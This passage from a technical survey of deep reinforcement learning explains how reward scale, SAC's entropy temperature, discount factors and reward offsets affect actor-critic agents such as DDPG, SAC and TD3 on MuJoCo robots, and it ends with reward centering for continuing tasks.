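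Reward scales also differ greatly between tasks. Henderson and colleagues point to HumanoidStandup, where a simulated human body has to stand up and the rewards can reach the millions. If that figure is the total for an episode, a multiplier of 0.005 would bring a million points down to HalfCheetah's 5,000. On HalfCheetah, that multiplier is in the range where DDPG learned nothing.

### Why a deep critic is more fragile than a table

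A new network's predictions are unrelated to the size of the rewards, unlike those of a table that starts at zero. A HalfCheetah agent that earns 5,000 points in 1,000 steps averages about 5 per step. At γ = 0.995 the effective horizon is 200 steps, so its critic has to move from its initial predictions to roughly 1,000.

| Reward scale | Reward per step | Prediction the critic must reach |
|---|---|---|
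| 0.001 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 10,000 |

At the large reward scales at the bottom of the table, the critic's predictions start far too small and have to grow a lot. At the small scales at the top, they start at about the right size, but the rewards are too small to stand out from the untrained network's noise. The actor still follows the critic's gradient, and Adam takes full-sized steps however small that gradient is. This could explain the failures below 0.01, although Henderson and colleagues did not test it.

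Another possible cause is the penalty on large weights in the critic's loss, which had a coefficient of 0.01. At a reward scale of 0.01, the squared prediction errors are 10,000 times smaller than at a scale of 1, while the penalty shrinks far less. The critic's updates may then mostly shrink its weights, and Adam does not correct this imbalance.

Henderson and colleagues were more concerned about large rewards because they suspected that large targets cause saturation. A tanh unit, for example, maps any input to a value between −1 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At an input of 3, it passes back only about 1 percent of the gradient, so the layers below it almost stop learning.

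The hidden layers in their DDPG agent, however, used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU never flattens for large inputs, but it can die. If its input is negative for every state the agent encounters, its output and gradient are both zero, and its weights stop changing. It recovers only if changes in earlier layers push its input above zero again.

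In *ANS*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined which reward scales produce dead units, meaning units that output zero for every sample in a batch. They trained DDPG and A2C on MuJoCo robots and counted the dead units. To isolate the critic, they divided its estimates by the reward scale before passing them to the actor. High learning rates produced many dead units, as expected, but large reward scales did not. A2C tended to have more dead units at a scale of 0.5 than at larger scales, and at 0.5 it never reached a good policy on the two-legged robot Walker2d.

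They argue that smaller targets require a unit to lower its positive outputs, while its negative inputs can stay as they are. Training therefore lowers the unit's bias (the constant added to its input), possibly until the unit never switches on. A lower learning rate has no such effect, because it shrinks every update equally. Changing the reward scale can even reverse an update. Suppose the critic predicts 2 and the target is 1. Halving the learning rate halves the downward step, but multiplying the rewards by 5 raises the target to 5, so the critic's prediction moves up.

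The evidence that dead or saturated units cause the poor scores is mixed. In the DDPG runs of Wu and colleagues on HalfCheetah, tanh networks averaged 1,803 points against 7,945 for ReLU, which is consistent with saturation hurting performance. But sigmoid units, which also saturate, averaged 7,730, and on Hopper they averaged 1,173 against 264 for ReLU. Leaky ReLU, a variant whose units cannot die, did worse than ordinary ReLU. These scores are averages of five runs, reported without any measure of spread.

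The critic's targets also change during training. A HalfCheetah that cannot yet run gets almost no reward, but later the critic must predict values around 1,000, so a reward scale that suits the start of training may not suit the end. Each update also changes the predictions used to compute the next targets, because the network generalises.

Wu and colleagues built a search for the reward scale into the training run. It keeps multiplying the scale by 8 as long as performance improves, then shrinks it in steps of 10 percent. At each change it also rescales the network's weights so that the critic's predictions immediately match the new scale. The search raised DDPG's average from 7,945 to 9,393 on HalfCheetah and from 264 to 1,234 on Hopper. In most cases the scale climbed to 64 before the search began to lower it.

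PopArt, which restored A2C's performance in Luo's game of Catch, cut DDPG's HalfCheetah score to 1,273. Wu and colleagues suspect that standardised targets do not suit ReLU networks. Their own method also involved per-task tuning, because it waited 500 episodes without improvement before changing the scale on HalfCheetah and 100 on the other robots.

### The customary scale of 0.1

When Henderson and colleagues ran their experiment, many researchers used a reward scale of 0.1 for DDPG. Duan and colleagues had reported 0.1 as the best value in a widely used 2016 benchmark, and Gu and colleagues reported the same that year in the paper that introduced the Q-Prop agent.

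Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested reward scaling with the DDPG code from the Q-Prop work, changing one setting at a time and averaging five runs. On HalfCheetah, unscaled rewards gave much higher returns than rewards multiplied by 0.1. The team could not find the source of the disagreement with earlier papers, partly because those papers often gave only tables of final DDPG results, without learning curves for every task.

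A researcher who copied the value 0.1 would therefore have trained a weaker DDPG on HalfCheetah than the same code could produce, and a new method compared against it would have looked better than it was. Islam and colleagues had trouble reproducing published scores in general. With their best settings, their highest average return for DDPG on HalfCheetah was 4,461, compared with 7,490 in the Q-Prop paper, even though they trained for about four times as many episodes.

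Henderson and colleagues reviewed the settings that related papers had reported. One of the papers they list that used DDPG as a baseline, on adding noise to a network's parameters, gives no reward scale. They also found that authors often did not report the range of values they had considered. Without that range, a reader cannot tell whether a reported scale of 0.1 was compared with 1 and 10 or only with 0.01.

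A reward scale tuned for one implementation may not suit another, even when a paper reports the scale fully, because implementations can differ in details that papers leave out. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of DDPG on HalfCheetah, each with a policy network of two 64-unit layers. The average scores were 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573, with standard errors between 385 and 606.

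### Newer off-policy critics

Researchers have since largely moved from DDPG to TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). Like DDPG, both are off-policy, meaning they learn from stored steps that older versions of the policy produced. Both train two critics and use the lower prediction, which counters DDPG's tendency to overestimate returns.

*POISE* (2026) derives the familiar result that multiplying rewards by a constant c multiplies TD3's critic loss by c², but adds that a real training run need not follow a scaled version of the original path or reach the same return.

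Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Reward Inflation*, where they slowly raised the reward scale during training. Over 3 million steps, their preferred rate of 2 percent per 100,000 steps compounds to a factor of 1.8, compared with about 17 at 10 percent and 0.55 at −2 percent. With SAC and ten seeds per setting, the average HalfCheetah return was 15,241 at a constant scale, 15,607 at 2 percent, 14,186 at 10 percent and 14,020 at −2 percent.

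These differences are small compared with a complete failure to learn, but the changes in scale were also much smaller than a hundredfold. On Walker2d, the 2 percent rate improved the return by 16 percent. TD3 benefited less. It learned faster on seven of eight robots, but its gains in final score were smaller and less consistent. The experiment does not isolate the effect of scale, because the replay buffer holds rewards from different times at different scales, which gives recent steps more influence.

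In the study, the share of dead units on HalfCheetah fell steadily as the inflation rate rose, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' 2018 findings. But the runs at 10 percent had the fewest dead units and still scored well below those at 2 percent. Methods that revive dead units or reset parts of the network reduced their number further, without consistently improving performance. Dead units can therefore be only part of the reason the reward scale matters.

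Layer normalisation also changes the effect of the reward scale. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) studies a TD3 variant that learns from a fixed dataset. In a maze task for a four-legged robot, larger rewards activated more of the critic's units and improved performance, provided that the critic used layer normalisation. The proposed reason is that layer normalisation fixes the size of the signals inside the network, so the critic can fit larger targets accurately only by drawing finer distinctions between its inputs. Without layer normalisation, the critic can instead fit them by enlarging its internal signals.

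Many newer designs rescale rewards automatically. SimbaV2, a SAC agent introduced in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), divides rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns. Removing this step lowered its normalised score from 1.617 to 1.395 on five MuJoCo robots, and from 0.892 to 0.852 across all 57 tasks. The ablation used three seeds and the confidence intervals overlap, so the loss is uncertain. It also doesn't show how multiplying the rewards by 100 would affect the agent.

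Reward scale still mattered in 2026, when Lupu, Spieler and colleagues trained SAC directly on a small four-legged robot in *The Open Ant*. The robot's reward at each step is the distance it moves in the right direction, in metres. At 20 centimetres per second, with one decision every 0.12 seconds, the reward is 0.024 per step. The robot learned poorly with a reward scale of 1, even though both networks used layer normalisation, but it learned to walk in all five trials with a scale of 100. Simulations with 30 seeds confirmed that larger rewards sped up learning. Lupu and colleagues attribute the poor learning with small rewards to SAC's entropy term, which DDPG does not have.

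## Soft actor-critic: reward scale sets how random the policy is

Multiplying the rewards disturbs learning in both DDPG and SAC, but it changes the best policy only in SAC, because SAC's objective includes an entropy term. Even a SAC agent that learned perfectly would act differently at a different reward scale.

### Why larger rewards mean a lower temperature

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trained the agent to maximise the sum over all steps of

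r + αH(π(·|s))

where H and α are again the policy's entropy and the temperature. The agent therefore earns a bonus in every state for acting randomly. The bonus also made training more consistent. On a simulated humanoid, five runs of SAC with different seeds scored much more alike than five runs of a version with a deterministic policy and no bonus.

If every reward is c times larger, each term of the sum becomes

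cr + αH = c · [r + (α/c)H]

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, and the bracket is the original objective with a temperature of α/c. Multiplying the rewards by 10 therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature by 10. Haarnoja and colleagues used this to drop the temperature from their formulas, fixing it at 1 and tuning the reward scale instead.

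In the actor-critic agents described so far, the entropy bonus enters only the actor's objective. SAC's critic also predicts the bonuses that the agent will earn later. For each stored step, its target is

y = r + γ[Q′(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is a random action from the current policy. The term −log π(a′|s′) is large when the policy rarely picks a′, and its average is the entropy. The actor then moves towards the policy

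π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

so the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their values divided by the temperature. Suppose a state has two actions whose values differ by 1, and the temperature is 1. The odds are e to 1, and the agent picks the better action 73 percent of the time. The table shows what other reward scales do to this choice.

| Rewards multiplied by | Equivalent temperature | Better action chosen |
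|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.995% |

A smaller learning rate would have prevented the jump to near certainty in the earlier example of a single oversized update. It would not help here, because the percentages in the table describe the policy that training moves toward, and the learning rate affects only how quickly the agent gets there.

The same rule applies to robots, which choose from a continuous range of actions. If the value falls off around the best action a* as −½k(a − a*)², the target policy is a normal distribution around a* with variance α/k. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies k by c, which divides the standard deviation by √c. With rewards 100 times larger, the random variation in each joint's command is a tenth as wide.

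### The Ant experiment and the per-task scales

Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale on the four-legged robot Ant. At small scales the policy became nearly uniform, so the agent barely used the reward signal and performed much worse. At large scales the agent learned quickly at first, but the policy soon became nearly deterministic, so the agent explored too little and settled on a poor way of moving. A scale in between gave faster learning and a better final score.

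The six benchmark tasks in the soft actor-critic paper needed three different reward scales. Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant used 5, the rllab humanoid used 10, and the OpenAI Gym Humanoid used 20. These scales correspond to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The number of action dimensions evidently does not determine the right scale, since the rllab humanoid has 21 and the Gym Humanoid has 17, yet the rllab humanoid used the smaller scale.

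Haarnoja and colleagues called the reward scale "the only hyperparameter that requires tuning". They used the same discount factor (0.99), learning rate and other main settings for all six tasks. Having a single sensitive setting is an advantage over DDPG, and an engineer can raise the scale if the policy stays too random. But the engineer still has to train the agent several times on each new task to find the right value. That value can also lie far outside the range from 5 to 20. The small robot of Lupu and colleagues, for example, learned well at a scale of 100.

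The Ant experiment does not isolate the temperature, because a larger reward scale also gives the critic larger targets. The temperature account predicts the near-uniform and near-deterministic policies, but the critic may have contributed to the poor scores. Scaling the temperature along with the rewards would separate the two effects. *POISE* shows that when both are multiplied by c, SAC's critic loss scales by c², as TD3's does when its rewards are multiplied by c.

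Both ways of setting the randomness are still in use. Della Libera (2024), in *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, used a fixed temperature of 0.2 on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, while noting that the temperature needs manual tuning for each task. A temperature of 0.2 gives the same best policy as the original reward scale of 5, but makes the critic's targets five times smaller.

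### A temperature that adjusts itself

A second weakness of a fixed temperature is that the right value changes during training. As returns grow, the differences between good and bad actions usually grow with them, so a temperature that works early in training may leave the policy almost deterministic later. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives the same reason for adjusting the temperature automatically.

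The automatic method comes from a follow-up paper of December 2018. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, no longer fix the price of randomness and instead fix the amount. The agent has to maximise its expected return while keeping its average entropy at or above a target H̄. In the standard mathematics of constrained problems, each constraint comes with a multiplier, a price for tightening it slightly. For this constraint the multiplier is the temperature, and the agent learns it by minimising

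J(α) = E[−α log π(a|s) − αH̄] = α(H − H̄)

where H is the policy's current average entropy. The slope of this loss is H − H̄. If the policy is more random than the target, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers α, which makes the reward count for more. If the policy is less random than the target, α rises.

The entropy target doesn't depend on the reward, so multiplying the rewards by c makes the multiplier c times larger but leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged. In principle, the reward scale therefore no longer affects the policy.

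Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to −dim(A), minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for HalfCheetah. Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is 1.42 + ln σ, so an entropy of −1 per dimension corresponds to a σ of about 0.09. Each joint's command ranges from −1 to 1, so the default target allows fairly small random variation around the mean action.

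"Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications" compares SAC with automatic temperature tuning to SAC with a fixed temperature tuned for each task, using five seeds on each benchmark. The automatic version worked well on every task, and the paper concludes that it largely eliminates per-task tuning. The automatic version also trained a real four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk in about two hours and 160,000 steps. The benchmark tasks have different rewards, but the paper does not repeat the Ant experiment by rescaling the rewards of one task.

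Such a test would also show how much the adjustment period hurts learning. Many implementations, including the one in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026), update the logarithm of α. With Adam, each update moves the logarithm by roughly the learning rate. If someone multiplies the rewards by 100, α has to rise a hundredfold, which takes about 15,000 updates at the common learning rate of 0.0003. The policy is too deterministic during those updates, which make up 1.5 percent of a run with a million updates but nearly a tenth of a run as short as Minitaur's, assuming one update per step.

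### Choosing the target entropy

Automatic adjustment replaces one hand-set number with another, the target entropy. The target has a default that works on many tasks and does not depend on the units of reward, but it does depend on the units of action. Doubling the numerical range used for the same actions adds 0.69 nats to the entropy of each action dimension.

Some recent agents change the default target entropy. Kleuker and colleagues lower it during training from −1 to −1.9 per action dimension, which narrows the standard deviation from about 0.09 to 0.04. For an underwater robot that follows pipelines, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses a target of −1.8 and also keeps α from falling below 0.018. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that safety-critical control may need a more conservative target.

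Some designs set the target entropy through a standard deviation, which is easier to interpret. *SCQ* (2026), a SAC variant with a pessimistic critic, derives its target from a standard deviation of 0.1, close to what the usual default implies. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a target standard deviation, partly to make the setting more consistent across tasks. An engineer still has to decide how much randomness a given robot can tolerate.

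That tolerance differs between robots. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this with an agent built on DSAC-T, a newer relative of SAC. The agent constrains the discounted sum of entropy over a whole trajectory with a budget of ρH₀/(1−γ), where H₀ is the usual per-step target and ρ is a new setting. The paper used ρ = 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d, because these two robots fall easily when their actions are too random, and ρ = 1 for its six other tasks.

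With the usual H₀, a value of 20 means an average entropy of −20 per action dimension, or a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. No useful policy is that precise, so the entropy stays above the budget and the temperature keeps falling. On these two robots, the constraint works much like gradually switching off the entropy bonus. The original SAC paper also gave Humanoid the least randomness of its six tasks, though it treated Walker2d like the other robots.

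Haarnoja and colleagues chose an average entropy constraint so that the policy could be more random where the best action is unclear and less random where it is obvious. The loss averages over a batch of states, so entropy can differ between individual states. Zhan and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they object that the standard method imposes the same entropy in all states. A more persuasive objection is that the method considers only the entropy of the current step and ignores how random the policy will be later.

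Even a well-chosen target entropy controls only the randomness of actions, and random actions do not guarantee varied experience. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained SAC to move a two-jointed robot arm to a series of goals. Normally the simulator returns the arm to its starting position every 50 steps. Without these resets, most of their ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, even though SAC adjusted the temperature automatically. The arm often stood still or got stuck at a joint limit for long periods. Raising the policy's entropy whenever performance stalled or declined recovered the lost performance on other simulated tasks and on a real robot. In those tasks, the right amount of randomness depended on how training was going.

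### The critic still depends on the reward scale

Automatic temperature adjustment acts on the policy, but the critic still has to predict returns in the units of the rewards. SAC therefore still has the problems that DDPG's critic has with very large or very small rewards.

The temperature is also part of the critic's target, so changing it shifts the values the critic has to learn. If α is 0.2 and a HalfCheetah policy has an entropy of −6, the entropy term contributes −1.2 per step, which adds up to about −119 in every predicted value at γ = 0.99. If the temperature then falls to 0.1, every target rises by about 59, even though the robot and the rewards are the same. At γ = 0.999, the same change in temperature moves the targets by about 600. In a task that can end early, the constant contribution can also change the best policy, as any reward offset can.

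Zhan and colleagues avoid this by training two separate critics, one for reward and one for entropy. Neither target contains α, which enters only when the actor combines the two predictions. They compared their agent with DSAC-T, whose settings it inherits, using five runs per task:

| Robot | SAC | DSAC-T | Separate critics and entropy budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,336 | 10,829 | 12,542 |
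| Ant | 6,427 | 7,086 | 8,640 |
| Hopper | 2,483 | 3,660 | 3,901 |
| Walker2d | 6,201 | 6,424 | 7,780 |

The gain over DSAC-T is 22 percent on Ant, where ρ had its usual value of 1, so tuning ρ for individual robots cannot explain all of the improvement. The gain on Hopper is small compared with the variation between runs. Each score is the best return from the last tenth of a run, so all the agents' scores are somewhat higher than their typical returns.

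*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* uses a simpler method, which shifts the entropy bonus so that it is zero when the policy has the target amount of randomness. As long as the policy stays near that target, the bonus adds almost nothing to the critic's predictions, so changing the temperature barely affects them.

Normalisation would directly address the scale of the critic's targets, but it can also change the policy in an agent with an entropy bonus. Two of the SAC variants that Kleuker and colleagues tested rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. They point out that this changes the size of the advantages relative to α, and therefore the effective temperature.

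### How the discount factor changes the randomness

The discount factor also affects how random SAC's policy is, because it changes the differences between action values. The size and direction of the effect depend on why one action is better than another. The table gives the probability of choosing the better of two actions at a temperature of 1, for three kinds of advantage. The calculation leaves out the entropy bonus's effect on the action values.

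| Advantage of the better action | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point now | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 point, 100 steps later | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| 0.1 points at every step from now on | 73% | 99.995% | 100% |

Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 thus has no effect on the first choice, but on the third it works like a tenfold increase in reward scale. A higher discount factor can also shrink the gap. In the nine-state chain, a step in the wrong direction lowered the return by 3.56 points at γ = 0.7 but by only 1.56 at γ = 0.95. At a temperature of 1, an agent would choose the correct direction 97 percent of the time at γ = 0.7 and 83 percent at γ = 0.95.

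Automatic temperature adjustment compensates for this only on average. It changes the temperature until the policy's mean entropy matches the target, but all states share the same temperature. If a higher discount factor widens the gaps between action values in some states and not in others, the temperature rises and the policy becomes more random in the states whose gaps stayed the same.

Engineers therefore still tune the discount factor by hand. Because the underwater robot receives a bonus for completing its route, its designers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 20. Farrahi and Mahmood found that standard SAC is more sensitive to the discount factor, especially when it is near 1, than a version for tasks without episodes, which subtracts the average reward.

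A high discount factor could also make the gaps between action values harder to learn. A good HalfCheetah policy at γ = 0.995 has values around 1,000, but two actions in the same state may differ in value by only 1. A critic error of 0.1 percent is then as large as the difference that determines the policy. Kleuker and colleagues tested whether SAC improves when the critic learns the differences between actions directly, either with a separate network or by splitting its prediction into a state part and an action part. Neither version scored higher than standard SAC or was more robust to its settings. Both used one critic instead of SAC's two, which may have hurt their performance, and the experiment tested discount factors only up to 0.995.

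The same study measured how much tuning SAC still needs with a learned temperature. It used about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, with random values for the discount factor, the learning rates, the batch size and several other settings. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, the best single configuration for all tasks scored 17.5 percent lower than the best configuration for each task. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, the loss was roughly 20 to 30 percent. PPO lost 37.9 percent on the continuous tasks, but the search ranges were centred on a configuration tuned for SAC, which favours SAC. The study did not vary reward scale, so these figures do not include any loss from a badly chosen one.

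A SAC variant with an improved critic reduced the loss on the continuous tasks to 13.8 percent and also raised the best scores. Its critic learns from stretches of 32 to 256 consecutive steps in the replay buffer, with targets that combine several real rewards with the critic's own predictions. The variant also used larger batches and a different update schedule, so Kleuker and colleagues credit the combination as a whole.

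## Tasks that never end: a discount of 0.999 and rewards shifted by 100

Most of the agents described so far train in episodes. A simulated robot runs for up to 1,000 steps, and then the simulator puts it back at the start. Many real jobs, such as managing a shop's stock, recommending articles or running an investment portfolio, have no such end. Researchers call these continuing tasks and usually score an agent by its reward rate, the average reward per step over a long run.

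The reward rate counts every step equally, so an agent that discounts needs a γ close to 1 to pursue the same objective. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1, and that how high γ must be depends on how the environment works, which the engineer does not know in advance. Continuing tasks also expose a sensitivity to the reward offset, a constant added to every reward.

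### When adding a constant changes the task

Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task raises every policy's average reward per step by c and its discounted return from every state by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ). The increase is the same for all policies, so their ranking doesn't change. Unlike multiplying the rewards, adding a constant also leaves SAC's best policy unchanged, because that policy's randomness depends only on the differences between action values.

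In an episodic task, the total bonus from adding a constant to every reward depends on how long the episode lasts. Take a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A 5-step route earns −5 and a 10-step route −10, so the short route is better. If every reward rises by 1, both routes earn 0. If every reward rises by 2, the long route earns 10 and the short one 5, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

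The one-legged robot Hopper shows the same effect in a standard benchmark. At each step until it falls, it gets 1 point plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. In an episodic task, the constant point makes staying upright worthwhile because a fall ends the stream of points. Farrahi and Mahmood turned Hopper into a continuing task in which a fall returns the robot to its starting position. In most runs, SAC then earned a higher reward rate than it did with episodes, but by diving forward, falling and starting again. It collected fewer than 1,000 points between resets, about what the robot gets for standing still through a whole episode. They then removed the constant point, which hardly affects the reward rate, and subtracted 500 points for each fall. With these changes, SAC did as well as the episodic version. The penalty was 100 points on Walker2d and 50 on Ant and Humanoid.

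### Four agents on 15 continuing tasks

In the largest test of both settings, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) at Meta trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on 15 continuing versions of MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs of 3 million steps per setting. Five tasks have no resets: Swimmer, HumanoidStandup, Reacher, Pusher and a version of Ant that can get back on its feet. Another five, based on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, return the robot to the start when it falls or flips, with a 10-point penalty. The last five use the same robots but let the agent control resets through an extra action that sets their probability.

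Wan and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 and, in a separate experiment, added 100 to every reward. They report each effect relative to a policy that acts at random:

change = (new rate − random rate) / (old rate − random rate) − 1

If random actions earn 1 point per step, the old agent 5 and the new agent 3, the change is 2/4 − 1, or −50 percent. A change of −100 percent means that the agent is no better than random, and anything lower means that it is worse. In the offset experiment, they subtracted the added 100 points before comparing. (The printed formula for the discount experiment has the 0.999 rate in both the numerator and the denominator, which would make every change zero. The formula for offsets shows that the denominator should contain the 0.99 rate.)

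Raising the discount factor lowered the reward rate in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and agent, with a median change of −12 percent. SAC's reward rate fell 68 percent on Humanoid with resets, but on Swimmer without resets it rose 685 percent and TD3's rose 709 percent.

Adding 100 to every reward hurt performance more. It lowered the reward rate in 59 of the 60 combinations, and in 13 of them the agent ended up worse than random. SAC lost 85 percent on Ant and 114 percent on Humanoid, both with resets. Subtracting 100 from every reward was nearly as harmful.

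Wan and colleagues checked each difference with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets of runs vary equally. The standard errors give a rough idea of which differences are reliable. On Humanoid with resets, SAC policies averaged 8.01 points per step with a standard error of 0.07, and random actions earn about 4.6. Losing 68 percent of the gain over random actions means a drop of about 2.3 points, more than 30 times that standard error. On Ant, SAC averaged 7.22 with a standard error of 0.05, so the 85 percent loss there is also far larger than the standard error.

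Smaller changes are less certain. TD3 lost 4 percent on Walker2d with resets when the discount factor rose, but the standard error of its reward rate is about 7 percent. DDPG lost 12 percent on HalfCheetah, where the standard error is 17 percent. Neither loss would be convincing alone. But losses in 53 of the 60 combinations are hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the tasks they share.

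The Swimmer gains are also unreliable because no agent learned a reasonable policy in most runs. The old rate was therefore close to the random rate, and the formula divides by the small difference between them. If random actions earn 0 and the old agent earns 0.1, a new agent that earns 0.8 shows a gain of 700 percent. Later runs with a modified TD3 suggest that the task is erratic. Compared with γ = 0.99, the result was 136 percent better at γ = 0.999 and 76 percent worse at γ = 1.

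### The constant inside every value

Why does a change that leaves the best policy alone do so much harm? Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, trace the problem to a result that David Blackwell published in 1962. In a continuing task where the reward rate does not depend on the starting state, the value of a state splits into three parts:

V(s) = r(π)/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s)

Here r(π) is the policy's reward rate. The relative value h(s) is how much more or less reward than average the agent collects when it starts from s. The error e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Only h(s) and e(s) differ between states, so the constant r(π)/(1−γ) cannot help the actor choose actions.

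Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B earns 3 points and the other two steps earn nothing, so the reward rate is 1 point per step.

| γ | Constant | Values of A, B, C | Values minus the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

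The values of states A and B grow to about 100, but the gap between them stays at about 2 points. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is off by 2 percent in one state can therefore rank them wrongly.

SAC earns a reward of about 7.2 per step on Ant, so the constant is about 720 at γ = 0.99 and 7,200 at 0.999. Adding 100 to every reward adds 100/(1−γ) to every value, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and 100,000 at 0.999. This raises the constant at γ = 0.99 to about 10,720.

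If the critic's estimates were exact, the constant would cancel, because the advantage is the difference between two values that both contain it. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the offset still lowered the PPO agent's performance by 46 percent on Humanoid with resets, although the agent rescaled its advantages to a standard size. The harm comes from errors the critic makes before the actor takes the difference.

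The critic also needs time to learn the constant. If its predictions start at zero, every reward is c, and each round moves every prediction to its target, then after k rounds the predictions equal c(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ). They get 63 percent of the way to their final value, c/(1−γ), after about 1/(1−γ) rounds, which is 100 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. SAC computes its targets with slow copies of the critic, which in these experiments moved 0.5 percent of the way to the current critic at each update. Even a critic that fitted every target perfectly would therefore need about 20,000 updates to get 63 percent of the way at γ = 0.99 and about 200,000 at 0.999.

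During that climb, the predictions for familiar actions can change faster than those for actions the agent has rarely tried. With a positive offset, a familiar action then looks better only because the agent has taken it more often. With a negative offset, unfamiliar actions look too good. A network generalises between actions, which softens the effect but also spreads errors.

A critic network usually has a bias weight, a constant added to its output. Naik and colleagues give two reasons why this weight does not absorb the offset. It settles at a value that depends on the network's other inputs and is generally not r(π)/(1−γ), and it is learned at the same time as the other weights rather than before them.

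The size of the constant does not fully predict the damage. On Ant with resets, SAC lost 9 percent in the discount experiment, where the constant is 7,200 at γ = 0.999, and 85 percent in the offset experiment, where it is 10,720 at γ = 0.99. This may be because an offset of 100 is present from the first step, before the critic has learned anything, while Ant's own reward rate grows only as the robot learns to walk. Humanoid fits this explanation. Random actions already earn 4.6 points per step there, so the task has a built-in offset, and all four agents lost between 42 and 75 percent when γ rose to 0.999. Every agent lost more on Humanoid than on any other task with resets. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

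### Subtracting the average reward

The remedy of Naik and colleagues, reward centering, is to estimate the reward rate and subtract it from every reward. For Q-learning, which has no actor and usually takes the action with the highest Q(s, a), each step uses three lines:

δ = r − r̄ + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

In these lines α is the learning rate, not SAC's temperature. The first line is the usual TD error, except that it subtracts r̄, the estimate of the reward rate. The second line is the ordinary value update. The third line moves r̄ by the same TD error, multiplied by a second step size η. If rewards keep exceeding expectations, both the value and r̄ rise, and the higher r̄ lowers all later targets.

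A simpler method replaces the third line with a running average of the observed rewards. This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following. For an off-policy agent, the running average measures the reward rate of whatever policy collected the data, instead of the policy the agent is learning about. If the estimate is off by k, every value is off by k/(1−γ).

Naik and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the average reward on a row of seven states. The policy being evaluated moved left or right with equal probability and earned an average reward of 0.25 per step, but the agent collected its data by moving right 70 percent of the time. The running average of rewards passed the correct 0.25 and settled near 0.5, while the error in the learned values fell, rose sharply and then fell again. The estimate based on TD errors stayed much closer to 0.25.

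The TD-error method does not remove the whole constant, but in a table it removes nearly all of it. If r̄ and all the values start at zero, the second and third lines keep r̄ equal to η times the sum of all the values. Suppose that the best policy visits all N pairs of state and action equally often. Then r̄ settles at

r̄ = r(π) · ηN / (1 − γ + ηN)

and the constant left in the values is r(π)/(1 − γ + ηN). With 100 pairs and η = 0.1, that is about a tenth of the reward rate, whether γ is 0.99 or 0.999. A reward rate of 100 would leave a constant of about 10 instead of 10,000 or 100,000. The equal-visits assumption is rarely true, so Naik and colleagues offer the formula only as a rule of thumb.

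The method was tested on a queueing problem in which the agent uses the number of free servers to decide whether to accept or reject jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. Each setting had 50 runs of 80,000 steps. The table shows the typical size of the largest action value late in training.

| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.42 |
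| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

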